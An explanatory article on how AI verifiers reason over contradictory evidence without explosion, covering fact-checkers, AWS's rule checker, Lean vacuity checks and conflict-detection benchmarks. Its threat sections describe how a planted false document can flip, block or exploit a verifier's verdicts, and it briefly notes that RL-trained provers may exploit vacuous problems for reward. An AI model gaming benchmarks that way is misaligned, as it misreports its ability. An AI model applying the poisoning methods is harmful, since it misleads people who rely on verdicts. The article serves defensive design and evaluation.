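# Reasoning with contradictory evidence without explosion in AI verifiers

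## What explosion is, and why conflicting sources raise it for a verifier

An AI verifier takes a claim and some evidence or rules and returns a verdict, such as supported, refuted or undecided. The evidence comes from sources, which may be documents, databases, people or other models, and sources contradict one another, either by accident or because somebody planted a false document. In classical logic, the logic of most textbooks, a single contradiction entails every statement. Logicians have known about this principle, called explosion, since the twelfth century. A verifier that strictly followed it would have to confirm any claim it was given after reading two documents that disagree about one fact.

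### Three kinds of verifier

A fact-checker judges whether documents retrieved by a search support a claim. A rule checker translates an answer into formal logic and tests it against a fixed set of rules. A proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a permitted rule.

Many fact-checkers build on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. According to *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), the FEVER benchmark set the usual form of the fact-checking task, which is to retrieve evidence and then label the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system for checking social media posts. A language model gives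 each retrieved item a stance (support, refute or irrelevant) and four quality scores between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then averages each item's four scores and adds up the averages on each side. The side with the higher total determines the verdict, subject to further checks by the model.

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, sells a rule checker called Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025 (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes two steps. Language models first translate a question and its answer into logical statements. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas all true, then tests those statements against rules drawn from a company's own documents. Suppose a rule grants parental leave to full-time staff after more than 12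 months, and a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about it. The checker finds the answer "yes, you are eligible" valid. The solver's step is mathematically sound, but the translation can go wrong because it depends on language models.

Contradictions can reach all three kinds. A mathematician can add an axiom that clashes with the others, and a staff handbook can contain two incompatible rules. Fact-checkers face contradictions routinely. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) observe in *EvidentialRAG* that most RAG pipelines treat the retrieved passages as mutually consistent, although sources disagree because facts change over time, some source is wrong, the wording is ambiguous, or nobody yet knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues add a deliberate cause: people on social media often write misinformation to imitate the style of an authoritative outlet.

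Their dataset, which gives some idea of the scale, comes from Community Notes, the system on X through which users attach corrections and context to posts. About 1.5 million posts had at least one note, and about 443,000 had more than one. From these the researchers extracted 33,686 posts whose notes took opposite sides and whose ratings pointed to a verdict. Not all of these conflicts are logical contradictions. The most common kind, at 33 percent, was a dispute over whether the post needed a note at all.

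### Five sources about one recall

Suppose a verifier has five sources about a batch of a drug.

- Source 1: the maker recalled the batch (r).
- Source 2: the maker recalled the batch (r).
- Source 3: the maker did not recall the batch (not-r). An adversary planted this document.
- Source 4: if the maker recalled the batch, shops withdrew it from sale (r → w).
- Source 5: the maker produced the batch in Ohio (p).

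Users ask the verifier about r, w and p, and also whether the maker is bankrupt (b), which no source mentions. The verifier has no label marking Source 3 as a plant. It has only what Zhang and colleagues call an evidence-level conflict, in which some documents support a claim and others refute it.

### How one contradiction entails everything

Premises entail a conclusion when they cannot all be true without the conclusion also being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Consequence* (2012) calls this condition necessary truth-preservation and finds a version of it in Aristotle. A contradiction is a statement together with its denial, such as r and not-r. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* calls a body of statements inconsistent if some contradiction follows from it, and trivial if every statement follows from it. Explosion is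 the principle that every inconsistent body of statements is trivial.

The usual derivation takes four lines. Here it runs on the recall example, with the maker's bankruptcy as the conclusion:

1. r (from Source 1)
2. not-r (from Source 3)
3. r or b (from line 1)
4. b (from lines 3 and 2)

Line 3 uses addition, the rule that an "or" statement is true if at least one of its sides is true, so anyone who accepts r may also accept "r or b", whatever b is. Line 4 uses disjunctive syllogism, the rule that if at least one of two things holds and the first does not, then the second does. People use both rules every day without trouble. Applied to lines 1 and 2, they prove that the maker is bankrupt from evidence that has nothing to do with its finances.

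The argument works with any statement in place of b. With not-b, line 3 becomes "r or not-b" and line 4 becomes not-b, so a verifier using classical logic would accept both that the maker is bankrupt and that it is solvent. The same four lines can also yield not-p, that the batch does not come from Ohio, although Source 5 is the only source on that point and nobody disputes it. The derivation does not use Source 2. A hundred more honest documents reporting the recall would not weaken it, because it needs only one statement of r and one of not-r, however many sources support each.

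Explosion also follows from the semantic definition of entailment, without any rules of inference. In the simple logic of this example, a model assigns true or false to each of the four letters r, w, p and b, so there are sixteen models. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion holds in every model in which all the premises hold. Without Source 3, the other four sources require r, w and p to be true and leave b open, so two models remain, one with b true and one with b false. The evidence therefore entails r, w and p, but neither b nor not-b. With Source 3 included, r would have to be both true and false, so no models remain. The evidence then entails both b and not-b, because there is no remaining model in which either could fail.

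This is easy to reproduce with a solver. The standard way to test whether evidence entails b is to give the solver the evidence plus not-b and have it search for a model. If it finds none, the evidence entails b. With all five sources loaded, the search fails whatever the claim, so a verifier that treats failure as proof will accept every claim. AWS's product guards against this by returning a separate verdict for contradictory input, which is a form of stopping.

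Paulson (2024), in *Contradictions and the Principle of Explosion*, points out that the four-line proof is circular in natural deduction, a common format for formal proofs. The step to line 4 splits into two cases. If b holds, the conclusion is immediate. If r holds, it contradicts not-r, and the only way to get from that contradiction to b is the rule that anything follows from falsity, which is the principle the proof was meant to establish. Paulson still finds the informal version convincing, and he adds that in many particular theories plain calculation independently leads to explosion. For example, adding 1 = 0 to ordinary arithmetic lets us prove that any two numbers are equal by multiplying and adding on both sides.

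A proof checker with contradictory axioms will accept a correctly formed proof of any statement. The philosopher Mark Colyvan illustrated this with a spoof proof, repeated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves; R both is and is not a member of itself; therefore the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem, is true. No mathematician would have accepted this proof, but a checker using the unrestricted set theory of the 1890s would have had no formal grounds to reject it.

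### Where the argument comes from

William of Soissons, a logician in twelfth-century Paris, found the argument that anything follows from an impossibility. His writings are lost, and the evidence for his discovery is John of Salisbury's *Metalogicon* of 1159. According to Martin (2005), in *Medieval (European) Logic*, John reports there that William, a former student of his, had joined the Parvipontani, the school of Adam of the Little Bridge, and had found this proof. John could not conceive why anyone would believe its conclusion, but Alexander Neckham, who wrote down a version at the end of the century, thought nothing was more obvious. In Neckham's version, if Socrates is a human being and is not a human being, then Socrates is a stone.

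Their disagreement was about what "follows" means. As Martin reconstructs it, the Parvipontani held that one statement follows from another whenever the second cannot be true without the first. An impossible statement cannot be true at all, so every statement follows from it. Peter Abelard, the leading logician of the previous generation, had also required the meaning of the premises to contain the meaning of the conclusion. A report of a recall and its denial cont ​ains nothing about bankruptcy, so on Abelard's view the argument fails. But his own system turned out to be inconsistent, and the Parvipontani's account eventually prevailed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) notes that explosion became part of standard logic only with the mathematical logic of the late nineteenth century. Logicians now usually associate the argument with C. I. Lewis, who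 revived it in the twentieth century.

Explosion matters for rule checkers because they apply formal logic to loans, leave and insurance. Paulson doubts that it matters to modern AI systems, because he holds that nobody should use formal logic to reason directly about real-world situations and that systems based on neural networks escape the problem by proving nothing. But AWS put a rule checker on general sale eighteen months after he wrote. He is right about fact-checkers in the narrow sense that no rule of inference forces a language model that has read Sources 1 and 3 to report a bankruptcy. A fact-checker, like every other kind of verifier, must still decide what to conclude about r and how far its doubt about r should spread to other claims.

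### What a good verifier should return

The right verdict is clear for two of the four claims, but for the other two it depends on what the verifier can learn about its sources.

| Claim | Classical logic on all five sources | A good verifier |
|---|---|---|
| r: the maker recalled the batch | both r and not-r | supported if it has grounds to trust Sources 1 and 2 over Source 3; otherwise undecided, with the conflict reported |
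| w: shops withdrew it | both w and not-w | the same verdict as for r |
| p: the batch comes from Ohio | both p and not-p | supported |
| b: the maker is bankrupt | both b and not-b | undecided |

Someone who knows that Source 3 was planted wants the verdict on r to be "supported". The verifier doesn't know this, and two sources against one is weak evidence by itself, since Source 2 may have copied Source 1. "Undecided" is therefore an acceptable verdict, but "refuted" is a failure.

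No source denies w, the claim that shops withdrew the batch, but a verifier can infer w only from r and Source 4, so it should be no more certain of w than of r. If the verifier came to believe Source 3, it still shouldn't conclude that shops kept the batch on sale, because Source 4 covers only what happens if there was a recall, and shops can withdraw a product for other reasons.

To judge b correctly, a verifier needs a verdict for missing evidence, which not every system has. Zhang and colleagues define their task with three verdicts, including "not enough information", but their system outputs only two and resolves ties as refuted, a cautious choice that fits their data. Under those rules, if no document takes a stance on b, both b and not-b should come out as refuted, whereas explosion makes classical logic accept both.

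### What an adversary can gain

Whoever planted Source 3 may have had any of three aims. The first is to flip the verdict on r, so that the verifier asserts that there was no recall. The second is to block the verdict, so that the verifier falls back to undecided. This is a more modest aim, but it is often enough. A seller with stock to clear may only need the recall warning to be missing, even if buyers aren't convinced that the drug is safe. The third is to get an unrelated claim such as b accepted, perhaps because the adversary is betting against the maker's shares.

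The third aim is easy to achieve only because of explosion. If a verifier applies classical logic without a safeguard, one false document about a recall can "prove" the bankruptcy, even if the document never mentions money. A filter for suspicious claims about the maker's finances would miss that document. The solver would not catch it either, because it takes its premises as given. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the checks validate any malicious or manipulated content in the input as it stands.

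A verifier has three ways to respond to contradictory evidence. It can report the contradiction and give no further verdicts until a person has dealt with it. That prevents the false verdict on b, but it also withholds p, which nobody disputed. It can repair the evidence by discarding or revising statements until the rest is consistent. The verdicts then depend on which statements it changes or removes, and an adversary will try to influence that choice. Repair also requires the verifier to find the contradiction, and one that goes unnoticed can keep producing spurious answers. Finding it is easy with five short statements and sixteen models. For large collections in a richer language, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, no general algorithm detects every logical falsehood, and the techniques for removing inconsistent information do not guarantee a consistent result.

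The remaining option is to keep all five sources and change the rules of inference, for instance by adopting a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail every statement. Deleting the principle of explosion is not enough, because the four-line derivation does not use it. The logic also has to drop a rule that the derivation does use, usually disjunctive syllogism, which people rely on whenever they rule out one of two possibilities and conclude the other.

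## Verifiers that detect a contradiction and stop

A verifier that stops on contradictory evidence must detect the contradiction and return a result that neither accepts nor rejects the claim. The proof checker Lean doesn't do either of these things by itself. A Lean theorem lists hypotheses and a conclusion, and Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects every proof, checks only that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses. If the hypotheses conflict, every conclusion follows, and the kernel accepts the theorem without a warning. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. It is true but useless, because nothing satisfies its hypotheses.

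### Vacuous theorems in Lean

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives a minimal example of a theorem about an integer x that assumes both x < 0 and x > 0. Because these hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion about x can be proved. People and language models can easily introduce the same fault accidentally when they translate ordinary mathematics into Lean.

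Ammanamanchi and colleagues take their worked case from an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an endlessly repeating word in the letters a and b, whose shortest period is N. To express "shortest", the Lean translation assumed that no number smaller than N is a period. But zero is smaller than N, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so in Lean zero counts as a period. The assumption therefore contradicts a fact that has a one-step proof. The paper prints a model-written proof that derives falsity from the hypotheses in a few lines and then the conclusion from falsity, without using any combinatorics. Excluding zero fixes the translation, and CombiBench has since corrected the statement.

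Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found a contradiction that is much harder to see. They were translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work of the US standards institute NIST, into Lean. One of its formulas concerns the Fresnel integral C(z), a function of a complex number z. C equals zero at infinitely many points in the first quadrant, where the real and imaginary parts of z are both positive. The library numbers these zeros by increasing absolute value and gives an approximate position for the nth one when n is large. The Lean version made four assumptions about a sequence of points z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on:

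- C is zero at every point in the sequence.
- Every point in the sequence lies in the first quadrant.
- The real parts of the points strictly increase.
- Every zero of C in the first quadrant appears somewhere in the sequence.

The assumption about real parts departs from the source, which orders the zeros by absolute value. No sequence can meet all four conditions, although the change looks harmless because a point close to the real axis has almost equal real part and absolute value. As the zeros get farther from the origin, their imaginary parts approach 0. Swapping the real and imaginary parts of a zero of C gives another zero, so the first quadrant also contains zeros with arbitrarily small real parts, including one with a smaller real part than z₀. The sequence must include that zero because it contains every zero in the first quadrant, but it cannot include it because z₀ has the smallest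 real part. From this contradiction, Lean's rules allow a proof of both the approximate formula and its negation.

Every language-model judge missed the contradiction. Mei and Douglas had GPT-5.5 compare the source with both the Lean statement and Gemini 3.1 Pro's translation of that statement back into English. GPT-5.5 judged the Lean statement faithful both times. The rival methods accepted it too: GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as plain judges; LeanScorer, which uses a language model to grade a statement part by part; and FormalAlign, a model trained to score how well the formal and informal versions match. The proof compiled as well. The contradiction isn't visible in the wording of the hypotheses, and finding it takes some knowledge of where the zeros lie.

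### Vacuity checks and what they find

A mechanical test caught the error. Mei and Douglas take a finished proof, replace the theorem's conclusion with VacQ, an opaque proposition about which Lean has no information, and compile the proof again. A normal proof should now fail, because its steps lead to the old conclusion. If it still compiles, the proof did not depend on what it was supposed to prove, and it most likely derived falsity from the hypotheses. Like the bankruptcy claim b in the recall example, VacQ is unrelated to the evidence, so a proof of it points to explosion.

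The test needs a finished proof, so it cannot screen unproved statements. It can also miss a vacuous theorem whose proof reaches the stated conclusion without using the contradiction, because that proof breaks when the conclusion changes. Passing the test therefore does not show that the hypotheses are consistent.

Mei and Douglas's vacuity check also looks for statements that a trivial proof method can settle. They ran it on three outside datasets, and experts then reviewed the flags on statements counted as correct in those datasets.

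| Dataset | Flags | Already labelled incorrect | New defects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Compilation (graduate mathematics) | 23 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| RLM25 (research projects) | 12 | no labels | 4 | 8 |

More than half of all these flags were false alarms. Many correct statements have short, routine proofs, and the check cannot yet distinguish these statements from empty ones. The figures for Beyond Compilation and ProofNet are also poor evidence about contradictory hypotheses, because neither dataset supplies proofs. Without proofs, the opaque-goal test could not run, and the check tested only for trivial statements.

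Language models are better at detecting more obvious contradictions. Mei and Douglas inserted impossible hypotheses into 20 statements from their library. GPT-5.5 flagged all 20 and Opus 4.6 flagged 19, while the vacuity check flagged none, probably because the altered statements had no finished proofs. A verifier therefore needs both kinds of check. On Mei and Douglas's dataset, 4.8 percent of the statements that passed all their checks were wrong, compared with 15.7 percent of those that passed GPT-5.5 alone. But the combined method also flagged 45.1 percent of the correct statements, compared with 17.6 percent for GPT-5.5.

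Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks used to score AI theorem provers for vacuous theorems and other errors, covering 13 released versions with about 10,000 problems. Their programs searched each statement for known traps, such as subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that a person still has to judge, but 398 come with a mechanical certificate that something is wrong. Of these, 199 are axioms, which assert a fact without proof, and 79 are counterexamples that refute the theorem. The audit does not count vacuous theorems separately, but they can make up at most the remaining 120, which also include other, smaller categories. Certified vacuous theorems therefore affect at most about 1.2 percent of the problems. This figure counts some problems more than once, because several of the 13 versions overlap.

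The real number could be higher. The audit's vacuity checker tries to derive falsity from a theorem's hypotheses with Lean's standard automation, mainly linear arithmetic and simplification. Unlike the opaque-goal test, it needs no finished proof, so it can run on any benchmark. But it finds only contradictions that this automation can prove, such as x < 0 and x > 0, and is unlikely to find one like that of the Fresnel zeros. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to look for a class of translation errors that includes contradictory premises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.18 and GPT-5.2 had 0.15, where 1 means perfect detection.

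A theorem prover that solves a vacuous problem gets credit for mathematics it has not done. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to find any loophole that raises their reward, so vacuous problems can distort a benchmark score even if they are rare.

### Amazon's IMPOSSIBLE result

Amazon's rule checker, Automated Reasoning checks, has stopping built into its list of results. Several language models independently translate the user's text into logic, and the share of them that agree becomes a confidence score. If agreement falls below a threshold that the customer sets, the system reports that the translation is ambiguous. The translation separates premises, which usually come from the question, from claims, which usually come from the answer. The customer's rules form what AWS calls a policy. The solver then compares claims, premises and policy, and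 AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* defines four possible outcomes:

- VALID: the premises and the policy imply the claims, so the claims cannot be false.
- INVALID: the claims are false, and different claims would be consistent with the premises and the policy.
- SATISFIABLE: the claims could be true or false, depending on further assumptions.
- IMPOSSIBLE: the system can make no statement about the claims, because the premises are faulty or the policy conflicts with itself.

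Contradictory premises can only lead to a finding of IMPOSSIBLE, although the definition of VALID might seem to cover them because of explosion. A VALID finding has to include a scenario, meaning an assignment of values to the variables, in which the claims are true, and contradictory premises allow no scenario. This also rules out SATISFIABLE, which requires one scenario in which the claims are true and another in which they are false. INVALID requires some other claims that are consistent with the premises, and there are none.

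Suppose a company runs the five-source example through this system. It writes Source 4 (if the maker recalled the batch, shops withdrew it) into the policy and supplies the other four sources as premises. Sources 1 and 2 translate into the same premise, so the second report of the recall adds nothing. The definitions then give these results:

| Claim | Without Source 3 | With all five sources |
|---|---|---|
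| r: the maker recalled the batch | VALID | IMPOSSIBLE |
| w: shops withdrew it | VALID | IMPOSSIBLE |
| p: the batch comes from Ohio | VALID | IMPOSSIBLE |
| b: the maker is bankrupt | SATISFIABLE | IMPOSSIBLE |

If the verifier stops when it detects a contradiction, the planted document no longer lets it prove that the maker is bankrupt, and doesn't reverse its verdict on the recall. But the document also prevents the verifier from giving a verdict on where the batch comes from, even though no source disputes this.

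An answer can contain several claims, each with its own finding, and the worst finding determines the overall result. IMPOSSIBLE ranks below INVALID, and only an ambiguous translation ranks lower. AWS advises customers who get an IMPOSSIBLE result to look first for contradictory statements in the input, such as "I'm full-time and also part-time". If there are none, the policy is probably at fault, and the finding can list the conflicting rules.

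How far a conflict in the policy spreads depends on how the customer writes the rules. AWS recommends writing them in if-then form. Two if-then rules with incompatible conclusions conflict only when an input meets both conditions, so most questions still get an answer. A bare assertion, however, applies to every input. In AWS's example, a rule asserts that the user is eligible for parental leave, and any input that mentions not being eligible then returns IMPOSSIBLE. If the company had put both Source 1 and Source 3 into its policy as bare assertions, every claim it checked against that policy would fail, even if the question never mentioned a recall.

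The solver can detect a contradiction only if the translation preserves it. If the language models drop Sources 1 and 2 and keep the planted denial, the remaining premises are consistent. The solver then marks the claim that the maker recalled the batch as INVALID, which is the flipped verdict the adversary wanted. The confidence score helps if the translating models disagree, but not if they all make the same mistake.

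### Language models given inconsistent premises

In a fact-checker that relies on a language model, the model itself has to detect and flag contradictory evidence, because there is no solver to do it. Several benchmarks test this by giving models a short set of inconsistent premises, and their results depend heavily on which answer counts as correct.

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models. Each prompt contained a chain of five if-then rules about made-up words, a fact that starts the chain, at least one irrelevant rule, and a statement that denies the chain's second step. The model had to say whether the last step is True, False or Indeterminate, and only Indeterminate counted as correct. The researchers contradicted a middle step so that a model had to work out the conflict and could not succeed just by matching the question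 against the denial.

Seven of the models were instruction-tuned models, which answer directly. Six of those never gave the correct answer, and the seventh gave it once in 320 trials. The other nine were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first. They scored between 7.5 and 72.5 percent. Most of the sixteen had near-perfect scores on consistent chains of up to 128 steps, so the length of the argument was not the obstacle. The position of the contradiction also affected scores, but the effect differed between models. One small DeepSeek model scored 90 percent when the contradiction came last and 55 percent when it came first, while two larger models did better when it came first.

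Islam and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own numbers. The prompt offered Indeterminate as an answer but never told the models to use it when premises conflict. True is not a mistake in classical logic, because contradictory premises entail both the conclusion and its negation. The correct answer in the rest of the benchmark was always True, so a model that prefers True would do well there and fail when the premises conflict. A score of zero may therefore reflect how a model understood the labels, and cannot show that it overlooked the contradiction.

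In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) instead counted False as the correct answer to every yes-or-no question about a small system of facts and rules once they had added a contradictory fact. Three models that had scored 100 percent on the original problems (BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama) fell to zero. The collapse may have been less complete than these scores suggest, because a model got credit for a problem only if it answered all of its questions correctly. Scored question by question, GPT-4o was right on 56.0 percent of 800 questions, and Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT on 43.9 percent.

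Given "A implies B", "A" and "not B", GPT-4o often pointed out the inconsistency while checking the premises but concluded B anyway. Bao and colleagues then trained two Qwen models to check the facts before deducing anything and to stop if they conflict. Both models scored 100 percent on held-out problems of the same kind.

But a verifier should not copy the convention that Bao and colleagues trained. In the recall example, a verifier following it would answer False to every question, including whether the batch comes from Ohio. That would refute a claim that the only relevant source supports, which is worse than withholding a verdict. Bao and colleagues also translated some of their problems into Lean. For the 12 sampled questions in the contradictory set whose answers can be derived from the premises, Lean accepted all 12 proofs, although other premises contradicted them.

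GPT-4o did much better on a different kind of test. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests 28 models on generalisations that allow exceptions, and two of its inference patterns involve potentially contradictory information. On those patterns, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o was right every time, Claude models scored above 80 percent, and an early GPT-4 Turbo scored below chance. Because GPT-4o scored 56 percent on one test with conflicting information and 100 percent on another, no single benchmark can measure how well a model handles contradictions in general. None of these benchmarks included the strongest models of late 2026. For someone building a fact-checker, the safest course is to define a separate label for conflicting evidence, explain it in the prompt, and test the model on that exact task.

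### What stopping costs

Stopping works well for proof checkers. A theorem with contradictory hypotheses contains a mistake that somebody has to correct anyway, and a delay does little harm. Stopping is also reasonable for a rule checker whose owner controls the rules, because the owner can fix a conflict once for all users.

Fact-checkers are in a worse position because they don't control their sources, which constantly disagree. Language models used as sources can also contradict themselves. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models which item came earlier in every pair from sets of twenty, and looked for answers that could not all be true, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. No model was fully consistent. Between about 1 and 9.5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's comparisons, depending on the set, conflicted with the best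 order the researchers' method could find. A verifier that stops at any contradiction would stop on every one of these sets, even though most of the answers are consistent with each other.

In the recall example, stopping leaves r, w and b undecided, which is acceptable. But it also wrongly leaves p undecided, so a user who asks where the batch comes from gets no verdict, even though the planted document does not mention the batch's origin. Anyone who can add one false document can therefore block every verdict that depends on the same collection of evidence.

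AWS's guide recommends, for other reasons, that each policy cover one specific domain, which would partly solve this problem. If the company kept a separate manufacturing policy with no variable for recalls, the system could not translate the reports about the recall into logic. It would leave them out, warn that part of the input had gone unchecked, and find p VALID. But the company would have to separate the policies before it knew where its sources would conflict, and doing so would help only with claims whose evidence shares no variables with the contradiction.

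## Deciding whether two sources contradict each other

A solver can find a contradiction between formulas, but most evidence arrives as ordinary text, so a verifier first has to decide whether one passage denies what another asserts. *A Study on Contradiction Detection Using a Neuro-Symbolic Approach* (Camarda and Ianni, 2025) compares two definitions. In strict logic, two sentences contradict each other if no possible world makes both true. The linguist Marie-Catherine de Marneffe and her colleagues proposed a looser test, under which two sentences contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. This is closer to how people read, and it covers opposite words, mismatched numbers and clashes with general knowledge, as well as sentences that differ by a "not". But it relies on judgement, and people and models can judge differently.

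### Real and apparent conflicts

Sources can disagree without either being wrong. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements between search results by cause, because each cause calls for a different response. The table applies these categories to the recall example, but it gives shared names their own row, while the paper counts them as a kind of partial answer.

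| Cause | A hard pair | Can both be true? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different dates | "Batch 4471 is under recall." / "Batch 4471 is not under recall." The maker lifted the recall in between. | Yes, each on its own date | Prefer the newer source |
| One name, two things | "The maker recalled batch 4471." / "The maker did not recall batch 4471." Two factories used the same number. | Yes | Say which batch is which |
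| Partial answers | "Pharmacies must return the batch." / "Hospitals may keep using the batch." | Yes | Combine them |
| Differing opinions | "The fault justified a recall." / "The fault did not justify a recall." | No, but the evidence may not settle it | Report both views |
| Misinformation | "The maker recalled batch 4471." / "The maker did not recall batch 4471." An adversary planted the second. | No | Disregard the false source |

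The pairs for shared names and for misinformation use the same words. No model could tell the two cases apart from the two sentences alone, because the difference lies in the rest of the documents or outside them. Cattan and colleagues met this problem when they searched Google for "When did Toyota first come?". The short extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car. A verifier that compares short extracts will find many apparent contradictions of this kind.

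Some earlier work did not separate these cases. *Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) instructed language models to report a conflict when retrieved documents gave inconsistent answers. Its real examples include "Scotch bonnet", the name of both a sea snail and a chilli pepper, and a pair of documents that give OPEC 14 members as of May 2017 and 15 as of June 2018. The statements in each example are compatible. *CRAVE* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model work out what the ambiguous names in a claim refer to before the search begins, which should prevent some of these mix-ups.

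Translation can introduce the same mistake into a rule checker. If the translator writes r for "the maker recalled the batch in March" and not-r for "no recall was in force in June", it creates a contradiction that the sources do not contain. Including the date and the factory in the formula prevents this, because the two statements are then about different things.

### How a model labels a pair

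A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns a probability to each of the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. It learns this from pairs that people have labelled. With Source 1 as the premise, a good model should label Source 3 a contradiction and Source 5, which is about the factory in Ohio, neutral. Contradiction is symmetric in logic, but a model may give a different answer when the two texts swap places, so a careful verifier tests both orders.

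NLI models usually learn from short texts and can fail on long ones. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, used an NLI model to check whether the answers of competing fact-checking systems followed from the documents they cited. For most teams, the model labelled about 80 percent of the answers neutral. The organisers then read 80 answers that the model had labelled neutral or contradiction, 20 from each of the top four teams, and found that 68 did follow from their documents. They suspect that the model failed because the documents were too long. The winning team's documents averaged over 4,000 words, compared with about 50 for the premises in ANLI, a collection of pairs that people wrote to fool NLI models.

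The sample left out every answer that the model had accepted, so 68 out of 80 is not a general error rate. The 68 errors were missed entailments, and the organisers did not measure missed contradictions. But a model that cannot find a supporting sentence in a long document will probably also miss a denial there. Splitting documents into passages helps with length but brings back the Toyota problem.

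A general language model can do the same job from a prompt containing the passages, a definition of each label and usually a few examples. Unlike an NLI model, it can use any set of labels, including the causes in the table above, and it can read ten documents at once.

### Error rates with and without a planted source

CONFLICTS, a benchmark by Cattan and colleagues, tests whether a model can name the cause of a disagreement. It contains 458 search queries with an average of 9.2 results each. Two annotators with linguistic training labelled each query and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They found no conflict in 161 queries, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions or research in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in only 5. Cattan and colleagues think misinformation is rare here because search engines rank unreliable pages lower.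 The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, named the right category for 65.3 percent of the queries.

In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in October 2026 on 406 of the queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3 percent on the same queries. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35 percent. The researchers also tested eleven decision models, which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. These scored between 50.0 and 67.0 percent and cost much less to run.

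Splitting the task into simple yes-or-no questions made every decision model worse. One question was whether all the answers could be correct. The model Jev 1.13 tended to answer yes for contested topics almost as readily as for partial answers, so it labelled 89 of the 102 queries with conflicting opinions as complementary.

Five cases of misinformation are too few to measure how well detectors catch it, so Khatri and colleagues made their own. They took 96 queries whose sources agreed and had another model rewrite one source for each query to state a plausible wrong answer. They then ran each detector on both the clean and the altered sets of sources. A detector misses the misinformation if it labels the altered set "no conflict", and raises a false alarm if it gives the clean set any other label.

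| Detector | Plants missed | False alarms on clean sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 29.2% | 24.0% |
| Jev 1.13 | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| Baseten Elephant-1 | 59.4% | 16.7% |

False alarms matter more when planted sources are rare. If one set in twenty contained a planted source, only about one in eight of Gemini's alarms would be real. A verifier could instead react only when the model chooses the label "misinformation". Gemini gave that label to 3.1 percent of the clean sets, so about half of its alarms would then be real, but it labeled only 52.1 percent of the altered sets this way. The decision models allow a compromise between these two rules. They rarely ranked misinformation first, but most gave it a clearly higher probability when a planted source was present, so a verifier could catch more planted sources by setting a lower probability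 threshold.

These plants were simple, with one wrong name or value in one source. An adversary who studied the detector could probably do better.

Khatri and colleagues also ran two checks that bear on the recall example. Removing every publication date from the sources did not significantly change the accuracy of any decision model. The models seem to recognise old information from wording such as "former" or "as of", so they may mistake a lifted recall for a contradiction if the documents contain no such phrase. Shuffling the sources changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's label for 9.4 percent of queries, compared with 3.4 percent when the researchers reran the same input. With the worst decision model, shuffling changed the label for 42.1 percent of queries. Verdicts that depend on the order of the search results are hard to defend, and running the detector on two or three orders would expose them.

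How much a verifier gains from knowing the type of conflict is less certain. When Cattan and colleagues told models the correct type, the share of responses that handled the conflict appropriately rose by 24 percentage points on average. The gain was 9 points when the types were predicted by a model. Khatri and colleagues found that predicted types improved results by 3.7 points when one language model judged the answers, but not at all when another did.

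### AVeriTeC and the label for conflicting evidence

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke each fact-check into questions and answers with web sources, then labelled the claim as supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last label applies to 6 to 8 percent of claims, depending on the part of the dataset.

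This label covers more than contradiction because it includes claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. One example is the claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions. The evidence gives a total for 2007, a lower total for 2017 and an estimated rise in carbon dioxide emissions in 2018. These three answers can all be true, and they conflict only in what they imply about the claim. A low score on this class therefore does not prove that a system fails to notice contradictions. However, a system that cannot report mixed evidence will also struggle with Sources 1 and 3.

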